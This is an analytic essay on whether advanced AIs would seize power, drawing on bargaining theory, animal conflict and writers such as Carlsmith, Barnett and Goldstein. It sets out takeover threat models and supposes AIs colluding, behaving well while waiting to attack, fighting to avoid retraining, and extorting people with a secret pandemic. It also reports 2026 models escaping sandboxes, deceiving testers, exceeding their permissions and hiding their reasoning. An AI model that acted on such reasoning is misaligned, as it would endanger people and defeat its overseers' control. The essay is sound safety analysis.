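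The other AIs might help the aggressor instead. Carlsmith suggests they could do so because they share its goals or because they make a deal that each expects to benefit from. Partners in a deal have to share what they win. If two equal partners want different things and each gets half, success is worth 0.5 to each, so they need an 80% chance of it to match the 0.4 they could have without fighting. With three equal partners, each gets a third, which is less than 0.4, so no odds would be good enough. Copies of one model that share a goal have nothing to divide, so they might stay united even better than the Western males at Ngogo did.

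The risk of a takeover also depends on whether AIs from different companies are likely to join the same one. Suppose each of two companies has a 10% chance of producing an AI that would join a takeover, and a takeover needs both AIs to succeed. If the chances are independent, there is a 1% chance that both would join. If the companies train their AIs in similar ways, so that the second would join 60% of the time when the first would, the chance is 6%. Carlsmith expects some correlation of this kind even between AIs from different companies.

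He suggests that some of the guards could be systems with no long-term goals. A system doesn't need such goals to look for hidden weaknesses in code or judge whether an action is suspicious. A monitor whose only goal is to check the current file would gain nothing from a takeover next year.

None of this would deter an AI that can gain power without attacking. Barnett says he is discussing violent or unlawful takeovers, and concedes that his argument does not cover cases where people hand over control voluntarily. Another commenter imagined an ideology so persuasive that people would accept starvation to feed the robot economy.

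### Damage to the prize

Stags can fight over females without hurting them, but an AI that went to war would be fighting over data centres, power stations and factories, which wars destroy. Like the conqueror of Carlsmith's ruined kingdom, it might win little worth having. If a war destroyed half of what the AI wanted, success would be worth 0.5, and the AI would need an 80% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

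The winner may also get less use out of what it has won. Carlsmith describes an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would then have to live abroad under a false name, so the money would be worth less to her than the same sum earned honestly. Similarly, an AI that had seized the world's computers might have to use many of them to guard the rest.

However, an AI that took data centres by hacking might get them undamaged. And if its goals called for resources far beyond the Earth, losing half the world's factories would delay it without much reducing what it could eventually obtain.

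### Dependence on people

Few animals depend on their rivals to survive, but for now an AI depends on people, who run the power stations, make the chips and replace broken parts. Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, says that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. They still could not have kept it going for long without people supplying electricity. Until robots can do all this work, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running.

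An AI's need for human workers protects people's lives better than it protects their freedom. A conqueror can use workers without their consent, and frightened people may keep the power stations running. They may also strike or sabotage the equipment, so coercion would not fully meet the AI's need for labour.

An AI's dependence on people may also only delay an attempt to take power. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of success whenever it attacks. If it wins now, its hardware will wear out, so success is worth only 0.3 and attacking is worth 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18. If it waits until robots can maintain the hardware, success is worth 1. Even if it has only a 50% chance of lasting that long without its developer replacing it, planning to attack later is worth 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. It should therefore prefer to wait, and its good behaviour in the meantime would not prove that it would never attack.

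| Cost | Why it may be lower for an AI | Why it may be higher for an AI | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Copies can carry on; a short-lived model has little to lose | One search may find every copy; retraining ends the goal | Lower, if the AI values its copies |
| Failure | It can plan and wait for a good moment | It has no practice, and a takeover has many steps | Higher now; lower with a large lead in ability |
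| Retaliation | Other AIs may join in | Humans and other AIs may unite against it | Higher, unless the AIs collude |
| Damage to the prize | Hacking can leave machines intact | War destroys what an AI would need | Depends on the method |
| Dependence | Coerced people or robots may do the work | Its hardware fails without upkeep | Higher now; lower as robots improve |

### One dominant system or several rivals

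The first three drawbacks in the table mainly affect an AI that might lose, while damage and dependence also affect one that is sure to win.

This matters for the premise that Carlsmith finds in the classic argument, that some AI could take over very easily by many routes. Bostrom calls a lead big enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Nobody could retaliate effectively against an AI with such a lead. But if winning left it with a ruined power grid and nobody to repair it, success might be worth only 0.3, and the AI would do better to keep its 0.4 even if victory were certain. The classic argument therefore depends on an AI that can win without much destruction and then run an industrial economy by itself or with forced labour. A superintelligence might manage this, but it is harder than winning a war.

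Tarsney describes the opposite setting, a world of many competing powers, where seeking power carries great risks and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. He leaves open how often agents with random goals would seek power if their chances of success were limited and failure had serious consequences.

As a rough model, suppose that every agent values success at 1 and failure at 0, and that the value of its best benign alternative is equally likely to be anything in between. An agent tries to take power by force if its chance of success, p, exceeds that value, so the share of agents that try is p. Nine in ten agents try if success is 90% likely, and one in a hundred if it is 1% likely.

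As p falls, the number of successes falls faster than the number of attempts. Among 100 such agents whose attempts do not affect one another, a p of 10% means that about ten try and one succeeds. With p at 1%, about one tries, and the expected number of successes is 0.01. Real developers do not choose goals at random, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show why the same thesis can be alarming about a dominant AI and imply almost nothing about one AI among many.

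A world with many powers could still go badly for people if all those powers were AIs. Carlsmith thinks we may well avoid a single dominant system, but only with the help of other powerful AIs, which might then collude or separately stop following instructions. He expects it to be much harder to avoid a situation where people keep control only because AIs choose not to take it, or because restrictions on them happen to work.

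### Which setting is closer

In late 2026, the best public systems were close together. The AI blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one general index of ability and was three points behind it on another. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) gives Astra 1,318 points and Fable 1,271 in a ranking for 3D modelling. If that ranking uses the standard Elo formula, Astra would win about 57% of direct comparisons with Fable. These tests measure useful work and are weak evidence of who would win a conflict, but they don't show either system having the kind of lead that the classic argument assumes.

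Unreleased systems may be further apart in capability. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some internal models are said to be far more capable than anything the public can use. The report gives no measurement, so it is hard to know how much weight the claim deserves, but it makes parity between public models weaker evidence than it looks.

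A small lead could also grow if AIs speed up AI research. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first of OpenAI's public models that OpenAI rates "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. Suppose one company is four weeks ahead of another. If ability, on some suitable measure, doubles every sixteen weeks, the leader is about 19% ahead. If AI research by AIs cut the doubling time to two weeks, the same four weeks would make the leader four times as able. This had not happened by late November, when, as Business Standard noted, no one had achieved fully autonomous self-improvement. Zvi thought that AIs able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

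Even then, Carlsmith points out, the first superintelligence would meet a world that slightly weaker AIs had already reshaped. Some would be earlier models at the same company, which might have spent months strengthening the company's security, and rivals' systems would be improving too. He is unsure how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast copies of AIs that were only somewhat better than people.

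The present looks closer to the setting with several powers, though perhaps not as many as in Tarsney's. A handful of companies make the leading models, and each runs many copies of its models. If all the copies of a model acted together, there would be a few large powers instead of thousands of small ones.

Developers have begun to propose limits on a leader's advantage. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. By waiting, it gives up a gain of about 9% if ability doubles every sixteen weeks, or a full doubling if ability doubles every two weeks. The wait narrows the gap between rivals if the leading company observes it, but widens the gap if only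 the trailing company does.

### Does ability make every option cheaper?

Optimists who argue from the coexistence of species reply that greater ability would make it easier for an AI to conquer people, but also easier to avoid them or cooperate with them. They conclude that we have no reason to think greater ability shifts the balance towards conquest. For example, if people invented a way to kill whole schools of jellyfish with electromagnetic energy, they still might not bother, because the same invention might let a diver deal with the odd jellyfish that came too close.

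The argument works for jellyfish because people want little that jellyfish have. A safe swim is worth about the same to people whether the jellyfish elsewhere are alive or dead. If conquest and avoidance both gain an AI 100, but conquest loses it 80 and avoidance loses it 10, then avoidance is better, and it remains better if both losses are divided by the same positive number.

The result changes if conquest is worth more. Suppose it is worth 100 to the AI and keeping out of people's way is worth 60, and the losses are again 80 and 10 respectively. The table shows what happens as ability grows, assuming an agent ten times as able loses a tenth as much.

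| Change | Conquest | Keeping away | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 − 80 = 20 | 60 − 10 = 50 | Keeping away |
| The AI alone becomes ten times as able | 100 − 8 = 92 | 60 − 1 = 59 | Conquest |
| The AI and its opponents all become ten times as able | 100 − 80 = 20 | 60 − 1 = 59 | Keeping away |
| The AI alone improves and can get nearly as much elsewhere | 100 − 8 = 92 | 95 − 1 = 94 | Keeping away |

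In the second row, the costs of both options have fallen to a tenth, as the optimists say. This saves 72 on conquest but only 9 on keeping away, because conquest had the higher cost to begin with. The AI would switch to conquest once it was 1.75 times as able as before. Even if both costs fall by the same proportion, once they are negligible the choice depends almost entirely on which option brings the larger gain.

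The third row is more encouraging. An AI's losses from conquest depend on how able it is compared with those who resist it, while its losses from keeping away depend mostly on what it can do by itself. If everyone improves together, only the losses from keeping away shrink. General progress could then make restraint more attractive, even though the same progress by one system alone would make it less attractive.

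The last row fits Barnett's view that takeover may become less worthwhile, relative to compromise, as it becomes easier. If new technology lets an AI get 95 without touching anything people need, it has little more to gain by force. It would still switch to force once it was 14 times as able, unless the remaining gap of 5 also disappeared. The optimists' claim therefore holds unless one system pulls ahead of its opponents and people still have something it wants and can't get peacefully.

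### Who pays when an AI misbehaves

Misbehaviour well short of a takeover can also set an AI back, as the events of 2026 show. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after another model gained unauthorised internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

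OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) explains in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI treated this decision as separate from the training pause.

The company clearly lost time over all this. It is much less clear that the AIs lost anything they cared about. A penalty deters an agent only if it takes away something the agent values, and we have no good reason to think that these models valued OpenAI's competitive position. A model that wanted to keep its present goals might even welcome a pause, because training can't change those goals while it is stopped. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to reuse its base model in later systems, according to Digital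 Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Whether the shelved model would see that as survival depends on whether its successors share its goals.

Some penalties fall on systems that did nothing wrong. When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it barred internet access for its most advanced models in general. Suppose that any one of 1,000 agents can trigger such a restriction, and that each of the other 999 has a 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance of a restriction is then more than 99% even if the last agent behaves perfectly, so this penalty gives that agent almost no reason to behave well. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is no deterrent either, since the company says that no incident prompted it.

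Shelving a model may work better as selection, as in dog breeding, than as deterrence. If OpenAI changes its training to make later models less deceptive, that can work whether or not GPT-6.1 Astra minded being shelved. But selection depends on detecting the trait, and according to the Axios report, some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning. If developers penalise only the deception they detect, they may end up favouring models that hide it well.

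A company that loses weeks whenever it finds misbehaviour in a model has a reason to look less carefully, or to judge a borderline model more leniently. Without common industry standards, a company that searches thoroughly can also lose ground to competitors that don't. OpenAI has called for such standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems do not fall behind, Business Standard reports.

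## What an advanced AI could gain by settling instead

An AI that could get most of what it wanted by working and trading would have little reason to start a war, even if it had a fair chance of winning one. What people offer largely determines how much it could get that way and whether it could count on keeping it.

### Earning instead of taking

Matthew Barnett rests much of his optimism on this peaceful alternative. In his comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he imagines an AI that campaigns for the right to own its labour, sells its services and spends the money on an enormous number of paperclips. It avoids using up resources in a war and the risk of being shut down if it loses. Barnett thinks this would often be the better plan even for an AI that does not share our values, so his argument doesn't require developers to succeed in giving AIs good goals. A comment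 on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* similarly points out that a standard economic model treats each person as entirely misaligned with everyone else, yet economic models of war don't generally predict a war whenever two sides want different things.

In Carlsmith's framework, lawful wealth raises the value of an AI's best benign alternative to a takeover. If wages and property raised that value from 0.4 to 0.7, while a successful takeover was still worth 1 and a failed one 0, an AI with a 60% chance of success would no longer have reason to try.

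Barnett adds that compromise suits any agent with some aversion to risk. Suppose an AI values a share of the world's resources at the square root of that share, so that each extra bit matters less than the last. Half the resources are then worth about 0.71 times as much to it as all of them, so it would need about a 71% chance of winning everything before it gave up a guaranteed half. But an AI that values every paperclip equally would need only slightly more than a 50% chance. Risk aversion therefore does little to restrain the paperclip maximiser, which is Barnett's own example.

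His case for such an AI rests more on its limited power. Replying to a commenter on his December 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he gives the example of a paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability. Theft, fraud or violence could get it imprisoned or deactivated, which would stop it from making paperclips. He excludes AIs that value something like stealing for its own sake, which he thinks are a small minority of possible agents. In the essay, he acknowledges that AIs do not yet have a lawful alternative, because they cannot own property or make contracts, and he proposes that people create one.

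Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He names Barnett among the people who had pushed back on earlier discussions of instrumental convergence, and he wants people to make cooperation more attractive to AIs. But in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, he is most optimistic about doing so with weaker systems. A superintelligence that could easily take control could get any reward people offered, and more, by doing so. Our bargaining power therefore shrinks as AIs become stronger. Another commenter on his framework is more pessimistic. This commenter expects the values of such AIs to have almost nothing in common with ours, doubts that people could commit to sharing the future with them, and so puts the value of their best benign alternative close to zero.

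### The deals that beat a war

Barnett also appeals to the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that because war is expensive and risky, there are, under very broad conditions, settlements that two rational sides would both prefer to fighting.

Let the prize be worth 1, and let p be the AI's chance of winning a war for it. The war costs the AI a and humans h, both measured as shares of the prize. On average, fighting is worth:

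- p − a to the AI
- 1 − p − h to humans

Now suppose the two sides agree on a split that gives the AI x and humans 1 − x. The AI prefers this to war if x is greater than p − a. Humans prefer it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − h, which means that x must be less than p + h. Both sides therefore prefer any split in which

p − a < x < p + h

This range has width a + h, the total losses from the war. As long as war causes some loss, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war.

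If the resources in dispute are worth 1 in total, the AI would win a war with probability 0.8, and the damage from war would be 0.1 to the AI and 0.15 to humans, then fighting is worth 0.70 to the AI and 0.05 to humans. Any split that gives the AI between 0.70 and 0.95 is better for both than fighting. The calculation assumes that each side values a share in proportion to its size. If either side dislikes risk, the range is wider, because a deal avoids the uncertainty of war.

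Humans get at most 30% of the prize in any of these deals and may get little more than 5%. The model does not determine where in that range the two sides will settle. Neither side has to fight, since the AI's ability to win a war is enough to secure it most of the prize. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) calls this the latent use of force. The hawks in the Hawk-Dove game did something similar when they took prizes from doves that ran away. A long peace between people and a powerful AI would therefore be weak evidence about how much control people still had.

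The range also moves as the AI gets stronger. If it were certain to win and would lose only 0.02 by fighting, humans could get no more than 0.02 by negotiating. If the prize were the world's land, 2% would be too little to live on, because eight billion people living as densely as the people of Bangladesh would take up about 4%, even without extra farmland.

Barnett is right that compromise is usually better than war, but people might accept a compromise only because they would lose a war. The AI would then have gained control over them against their will, which is a takeover even if it is peaceful.

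Thompson (2025) uses an economic model to argue that even an acquisitive superintelligence would not take everything. If people can flee to rival AIs, competition limits how much each AI can take. If a single AI has them trapped, it benefits from everything they produce, so it has a reason to keep them productive. Suppose people make goods worth 10 a year when they can keep half, but stop working if the AI seizes everything. Seizing everything brings the AI 10 once, while taking half brings it 5 every year, which adds up to more by the third year. Even an AI with no long-term stake has a reason to trade on credit instead of stealing, because people can withhold what they have not yet produced.

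Thompson calls the AI in the second case a rational autocrat, so this argument is about how it would treat people after it had won. The argument also requires human work to be worth something to the AI. If robots could do the same work more cheaply, the AI would lose little when people stopped working.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Wars happen, so something must sometimes keep the sides from reaching a deal. Fearon argues that if both sides are rational, essentially two mechanisms can explain this. One is private information, where each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. The other is a commitment problem, where both would gain from a deal but one cannot credibly promise to keep it. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture also includes indivisible prizes, and Slantchev adds the costs of peace.

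Suppose the AI knows that its chance of winning is 0.8, but people think it is 0.3. The AI will not accept less than 0.70, which is 0.8 minus its cost of war. People will not offer more than 0.45, which is 0.3 plus their own cost of war, so no deal satisfies both. With these costs, this happens whenever the AI rates its chances more than 25 percentage points higher than people do.

The AI might try to show people that they have misjudged its strength. Stags can safely show their strength by roaring and pushing, but an AI that revealed how it could break into the power grid would help engineers fix the flaw. It could instead tell people it was strong, but a weak AI would say the same if people rewarded it for that.

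In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are especially likely to disagree about how strong each side is. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought such a war, and it might involve unfamiliar weapons and an opponent with no body to injure. He grants that both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. But they may analyse the evidence differently, and many people may assume that an AI will always be docile. Someone who thinks the AI has no chance of winning will not offer it more than 0.15 in the example, and may see no reason to negotiate.

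Some prizes are hard to divide. Two sides can share computing power, but they can't both have the final say over the next AI's goals. Slantchev's lecture discusses side-payments and shared control as ways around this. A lottery would also work, but only if both sides could commit to the result. If the AI won the whole prize with probability 0.8 and nobody fought, both sides would on average do better than in a war. Without that commitment, the loser could still fight instead of accepting nothing.

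Peace can also use up resources, since people might have to monitor the AI constantly while the AI worked to evade them. If this used up more than a quarter of the prize in the example, no split of the remainder would leave both sides better off than war.

### When one side is getting stronger

Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose the AI has a 0.3 chance of winning today, but that chance will rise to 0.8 before the two sides divide the prize. War lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1 and the humans' by 0.15, as before.

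| | Now | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Value of fighting to the AI | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Value of fighting to humans | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Most that humans could get in a deal | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Humans get 0.55 on average by fighting now. If they wait, they can get at most 0.30, because the AI will be able to get 0.70 by force and won't settle for less. So they do better by attacking while they are still strong.

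Both sides would be better off if the AI promised humans 0.60 later and kept its promise. Humans would get 0.60 instead of 0.55, and the AI would get 0.40 instead of the 0.20 it can expect from a war today. But once the AI is strong enough to get 0.70 by fighting, it has no reason to keep a promise that leaves it with 0.40. Humans can foresee this, so they don't accept the promise, even if it is sincere.

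The shift in power rules out peace only if it is larger than the total losses from war. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 0.3 to 0.5, humans could get up to 0.60 by waiting, compared with 0.55 by fighting. Peace would then be possible, though humans would still have to get a good deal within the range of possible settlements.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift. AI systems improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may help to improve themselves. He notes that Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop such a shift. Sudden changes are the most dangerous, since later work by Fearon suggests that rational sides may be able to keep renegotiating while power shifts gradually. But people could still lose most of what they have without a war, by giving up a little in each renegotiation until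 they were left with 0.30 or less.

Some agreements would shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are a right for AIs to improve themselves and an off switch that people control. Suppose an AI has a 0.5 chance of winning and accepts an off switch that lowers it to 0.1. Before accepting, it could have got 0.40 by fighting. With the switch installed, people would lose only 0.25 by fighting it (its 0.1 chance plus their own cost of 0.15), so they have no reason to let it keep more than that. The AI therefore needs some assurance that people won't use their new advantage to reopen the deal.

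Humans and AIs may also find it hard to keep a war limited. Goldstein compares the choice to a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If one side goes all out while the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the second gets nothing. Restraint is therefore better only for a side that is more than 50% confident the other will also hold back. Human enemies can sometimes reach that confidence without talking, because both recognise an obvious limit, such as a coastline or a rule against bombing cities. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so there may be no such limit that protects both sides.

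Goldstein concludes that a war between humans and AIs is relatively likely. His analysis gives good reasons why negotiations could fail, but it doesn't show how often they would. Human states also bluff, rise and decline, yet most of their disputes do not end in war, as Goldstein points out. His better argument is that the institutions that help states avoid war were developed for dealings between people and may not work with AIs.

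He also limits the analysis to AIs about as powerful as humans. Much weaker AIs pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no more need to bargain with us than we have to bargain with ants. The risk of war he describes may therefore last only for a limited time, after which people could have little left to bargain with.

Goldstein suggests lowering the risk by measuring AI abilities more carefully, limiting how quickly they grow, and designing AIs that analyse information more as people do. He also suggests giving AIs physical territory, so that both sides have something similar to protect, and letting them take part in democratic politics. Limiting growth would address the power shift in the table most directly. If the AI's chance of winning stayed at 0.3, it would gain no more by breaking the agreement tomorrow than by breaking it today.

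### Rights and deals

Peter Salib and Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. They argue for these rights to keep humans safe, not for the AIs' own sake. They expect the rights to allow many small, mutually beneficial transactions over a long period, and think the gains from this trade would far exceed those from war.

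Small transactions help with the commitment problem because neither side has to trust the other with much at once. Suppose each trade is worth 0.02 to an AI, and that cheating once would bring it 0.1 but end all future trade. An AI that expects 50 more trades would lose 1 in future trade to gain 0.1 by cheating. People can impose that loss without a court by refusing to trade with it again.

But trade can also make an AI more powerful. Suppose that rights raise the value of its best benign alternative from 0.4 to 0.5, and that the property it acquires raises its chance of a successful takeover from 0.3 to 0.6. It had no reason to attack before (0.3 is less than 0.4), but it does now (0.6 is more than 0.5). Carlsmith warns more generally that rewards in the form of resources or freedom can undermine efforts to limit what AIs can do. Rights would therefore be safest if they let an AI satisfy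 its goals without greatly improving its chances in a conflict, though the two may be hard to separate.

A commenter on Barnett's essay compared its proposal to ending burglary by giving burglars our money. The commenter argued that a capable AI will look for ways to get around any law that keeps it from something it wants. An AI that can own property can get more paperclips, but it might get even more if it can also start a pandemic in secret. In the commenter's example, the AI would double its wealth if the people it worked with fell ill and died, and it has a 40% chance of being caught. If it loses everything when caught, starting the pandemic multiplies its wealth by 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, on average, so it goes ahead.

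Fearon's theory implies that both sides would prefer a deal, but here the deal would be extortion, with people paying the AI not to release the disease. The AI could demand more five minutes later, and other AIs could demand payment too. The AI might also be unable to threaten people openly, because its plan works only if nobody suspects it.

Barnett replies that he wants carefully chosen rights and would also keep some controls on AIs. He points out that people with very different preferences mostly live together peacefully. The commenter thinks this is largely because nearly everyone has a strong desire to fit in, which AIs may not share. Neither can show how much of this peace comes from incentives and how much from the desire to fit in. In the example, the AI would lose on average if the chance of being caught were above 50%, so property rights make cheating less attractive only if people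 can catch enough of the cheats.

Carlsmith considers more specific offers, such as a developer promising to reward an AI, or not to penalise it, if it reports that it or another AI has been misbehaving. The developer may not know what the AI wants, but could save a copy of the AI and reward it later, once researchers understand its motives better. The developer could also reward only the reports it can check. General legal protections might help even if every AI received them, because an AI that overthrew the legal order would lose them.

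An offer only works if the AI believes it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that it will when the developer really has arranged to deliver what it offers, since a very capable AI should be good at recognising the truth. However, researchers have sometimes made false offers to AI systems in experiments. As Carlsmith understands it, Anthropic once promised to deploy a model if it revealed its true goal, and then did not deploy it. He suggests setting aside a channel that people never use to lie to AIs. Other AIs might also compete for a system's help by offering it a share of what they would gain from a takeover, and people would then have to offer more.

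In the bargaining model, each 0.01 added to the AI's cost of war also adds 0.01 to the most that humans could get. Carlsmith nevertheless advises against deterring AIs by threatening to do things simply because the AIs would hate them. He objects on moral grounds, and he thinks a future in which powerful agents carry out such threats against each other could be among the worst possible. He is more comfortable with withdrawing a benefit from an AI that breaks an agreement, much as you might stop paying a plumber who stole from you.

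### When an AI is about to be replaced

All these offers work only if the AI expects to be around long enough to benefit. In the trading example, an AI that expects 50 more trades has good reason to be honest, but one that expects three before its developer replaces it would gain 0.1 by cheating and lose only 0.06.

Barnett describes AIs that people can modify or shut down at any time as in a desperate situation from the perspective of their own values. They resemble Enquist and Leimar's animals that have nothing to lose by fighting, except that people decide how much future an AI has. An AI whose developer is about to retrain it to pursue a different goal is also in the position that humans occupied in the table, because its power is about to fall. Suppose it now has a 0.3 chance of winning, and retraining would reduce this to zero. With the same costs of war, it can expect 0.20 by fighting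 now. After retraining it, people would concede at most 0.15, which is their cost of war. The AI therefore does better by fighting now, even though it would probably lose.

Both sides would again gain from a binding agreement. If people could guarantee that a quarter of the prize would serve the AI's original goal, the AI would get 0.25 instead of 0.20, and people would get 0.75 instead of 0.55. But the AI that cared about the agreement would no longer be around to object if people broke it. A contract that courts would enforce, or a saved copy that people had promised to reward, might make up for this.

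A promise to keep an AI running may only lead it to wait for a better opportunity to attack. Suppose an attack today has a 20% chance of success, and an attack next year would have a 50% chance. If the AI has only a 30% chance of surviving until then, waiting gives it a 15% chance of success, so it attacks now. If the developer raises its chance of survival to 80%, waiting gives it a 40% chance. The promise has prevented today's attack but raised the overall chance of a successful takeover from 20% to 40%. To prevent both attacks, the developer must also offer the AI a peaceful future that it values more than a 50% chance of a successful takeover, so that it still prefers peace next year.

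The evidence that real AIs would respond to replacement in this way is mostly indirect, drawn from the behaviour of animals with no future and the theory of declining powers. Neither shows what an AI would want. *Beyond control*, an essay in favour of legal rights for AIs, argues that AI systems showed survival instincts in recent experiments where people threatened them. But a system that misbehaves under threat may also misbehave without one. To show that the prospect of replacement makes a difference, researchers would have to compare the same system with and without that prospect.

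### Modest and unlimited goals

An AI with a long future may still have little to gain from force if its goals are easy to satisfy. Carlsmith calls such goals resource-satiable because a small amount of resources achieves most of what the agent wants, and further amounts add less and less. He thinks these are the goals people could reward with the fewest resources. People could quickly give a thousand paperclips to an AI that wants only that many, but the same offer would barely satisfy an AI that wants as many as possible. If the first AI already expected to get its thousand, though, promising them would not change its behaviour much.

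*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a March 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, recommends satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources. Its main example is an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants high scores so much that it does sloppy safety work and exploits flaws in how people grade it. If developers simply gave it the high scores, it might concentrate on the work. The essay recommends this only if the AI has not been caught behaving dangerously and the policy would not make it much less useful or risk giving it more ambitious goals. It also says developers should first try to avoid creating unwanted preferences.

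*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that an AI will probably have many preferences. People want only so much oxygen, but most would take an easy opportunity to become vastly richer or improve the world. If even one of an AI's preferences has no limit, the AI as a whole will always want more.

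Even an AI that always wants more resources may not think a takeover is worth the risk. Suppose 90% of what it values comes from modest goals that people can fully satisfy, and the other 10% is proportional to its share of the world's resources. A peaceful arrangement that meets the modest goals and gives it 1% of those resources is worth 0.9 + 0.001, or 0.901. A successful takeover is worth 1. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, a takeover is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 90.1%.

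But if people keep satisfying the AI's modest goals whatever it does, a failed takeover attempt leaves it with 0.9, and it loses only the 0.001 it had from its small share of the world's resources. It should then attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 1%. Satisfying an AI's modest goals therefore makes it much safer only if it can lose those benefits by misbehaving, so Redwood Research's condition about dangerous behaviour is very important.

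Nobody knows how modest the goals of advanced AIs will be. Carlsmith sees no strong argument that companies would find it useful to build AIs with goals that extend over unlimited time. Many of the tasks that people want done are short, and even longer ones, such as helping a company grow for five years or managing someone's retirement savings, come to an end. This is some reason to expect limited goals, though training may not produce the goals that companies have reason to want. The argument for unlimited goals rests mainly on a comparison with people, whose desires came from evolution rather than AI training. One point in its favor is that a single unlimited preference is enough to make an AI want more than people can give it.

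## Whether present AI systems respond to costs and returns

AI systems can show whether an agent that never evolved would use force when force benefits it. Researchers can also run the same contest a thousand times with an AI, changing only the penalty for losing, which they can't do with a chimpanzee. Few experiments so far have been that well controlled, and most recent ones use language models, which learned from text written by humans, who did evolve.

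### Selection, training and planning

Behaviour can come to fit payoffs through selection over generations, through reward during training, or through planning at the moment of choice.

Selection doesn't have to change any individual, since hawks can become rarer even if every hawk goes on fighting all its life. Biologists often describe this with the replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads faster the more common it already is and the further its payoff exceeds the population's average. In the Hawk-Dove game, with p as the share of hawks, V as the value of the prize and C as the loss from injury, the equation is

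rate of change of p = p(1 − p)(V − pC)/2

This gives the same stable share of hawks as before, V/C.

Training changes an individual agent by rewarding some of the actions it tries. The reward is a number that developers have attached to certain results, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned more. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) explains that when many such agents interact, their combined behaviour approximately follows a replicator equation in which expected reward takes the place of reproductive success. With V at 20 and C at 100, a group of learning agents could therefore drift towards playing hawk 20% of the time, even though they do not reproduce.

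A planning agent predicts the outcome of each option and picks the best, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Such an agent can respond to a danger that neither it nor any ancestor has faced.

A sudden change in the payoffs would show which process produces the behavior. Suppose fighting has always been beneficial and an experimenter makes it ruinous. A planner that knows about the change stops at once. An agent that relies on trained habits keeps fighting until it has lost often enough to learn not to. An animal with a fixed inherited rule may never stop, and only its descendants will behave differently. The young ant queen who gave way to a sister with a missing jaw may have been following such a rule.

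The animal evidence mainly concerns selection. Many animals also learn, and chimpanzees may plan, but selection produced these abilities and the appetites they serve. Selection, learning and planning can all apply to AI. Developers choose which models to keep, much as breeders choose dogs, and they also train models by reward. Many recent models reason at length before they act. Language models also imitate, because they first learn to predict huge amounts of human text.

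### Learning to attack

The clearest evidence that an agent can learn payoff-dependent aggression without evolving comes from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), in which pairs of agents played a simple video game called Gathering. The agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1, and each apple grows back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival. Hitting the rival earns no reward, but two hits remove it from the game for a set time. The agents were small neural networks that learned over 40 million steps, using only the image of the game and their rewards.

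The researchers varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a hit kept the rival away. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or a hit kept the rival away longer.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose one apple appears every ten frames and two agents share the apples equally, so each collects 0.05 apples per frame. An agent that removes its rival for 25 frames gains the rival's share, 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 apples. If the attack takes ten frames in which the attacker collects nothing, it loses 0.5 apples, for a net gain of 0.75. If removal lasts only five frames, the attacker gains 0.25 apples, which is less than the 0.5 it loses. When apples are so plentiful that both agents already collect them as fast as they can, removing the rival gains nothing.

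Leibo and colleagues call the length of removal the "conflict-cost", but it is a cost only to the agent that gets hit, since the other agent gets time alone with the apples. A longer removal therefore raises both V and C, so the experiment shows that aggression rises with what there is to gain, but not whether a higher cost alone would make the agents hold back.

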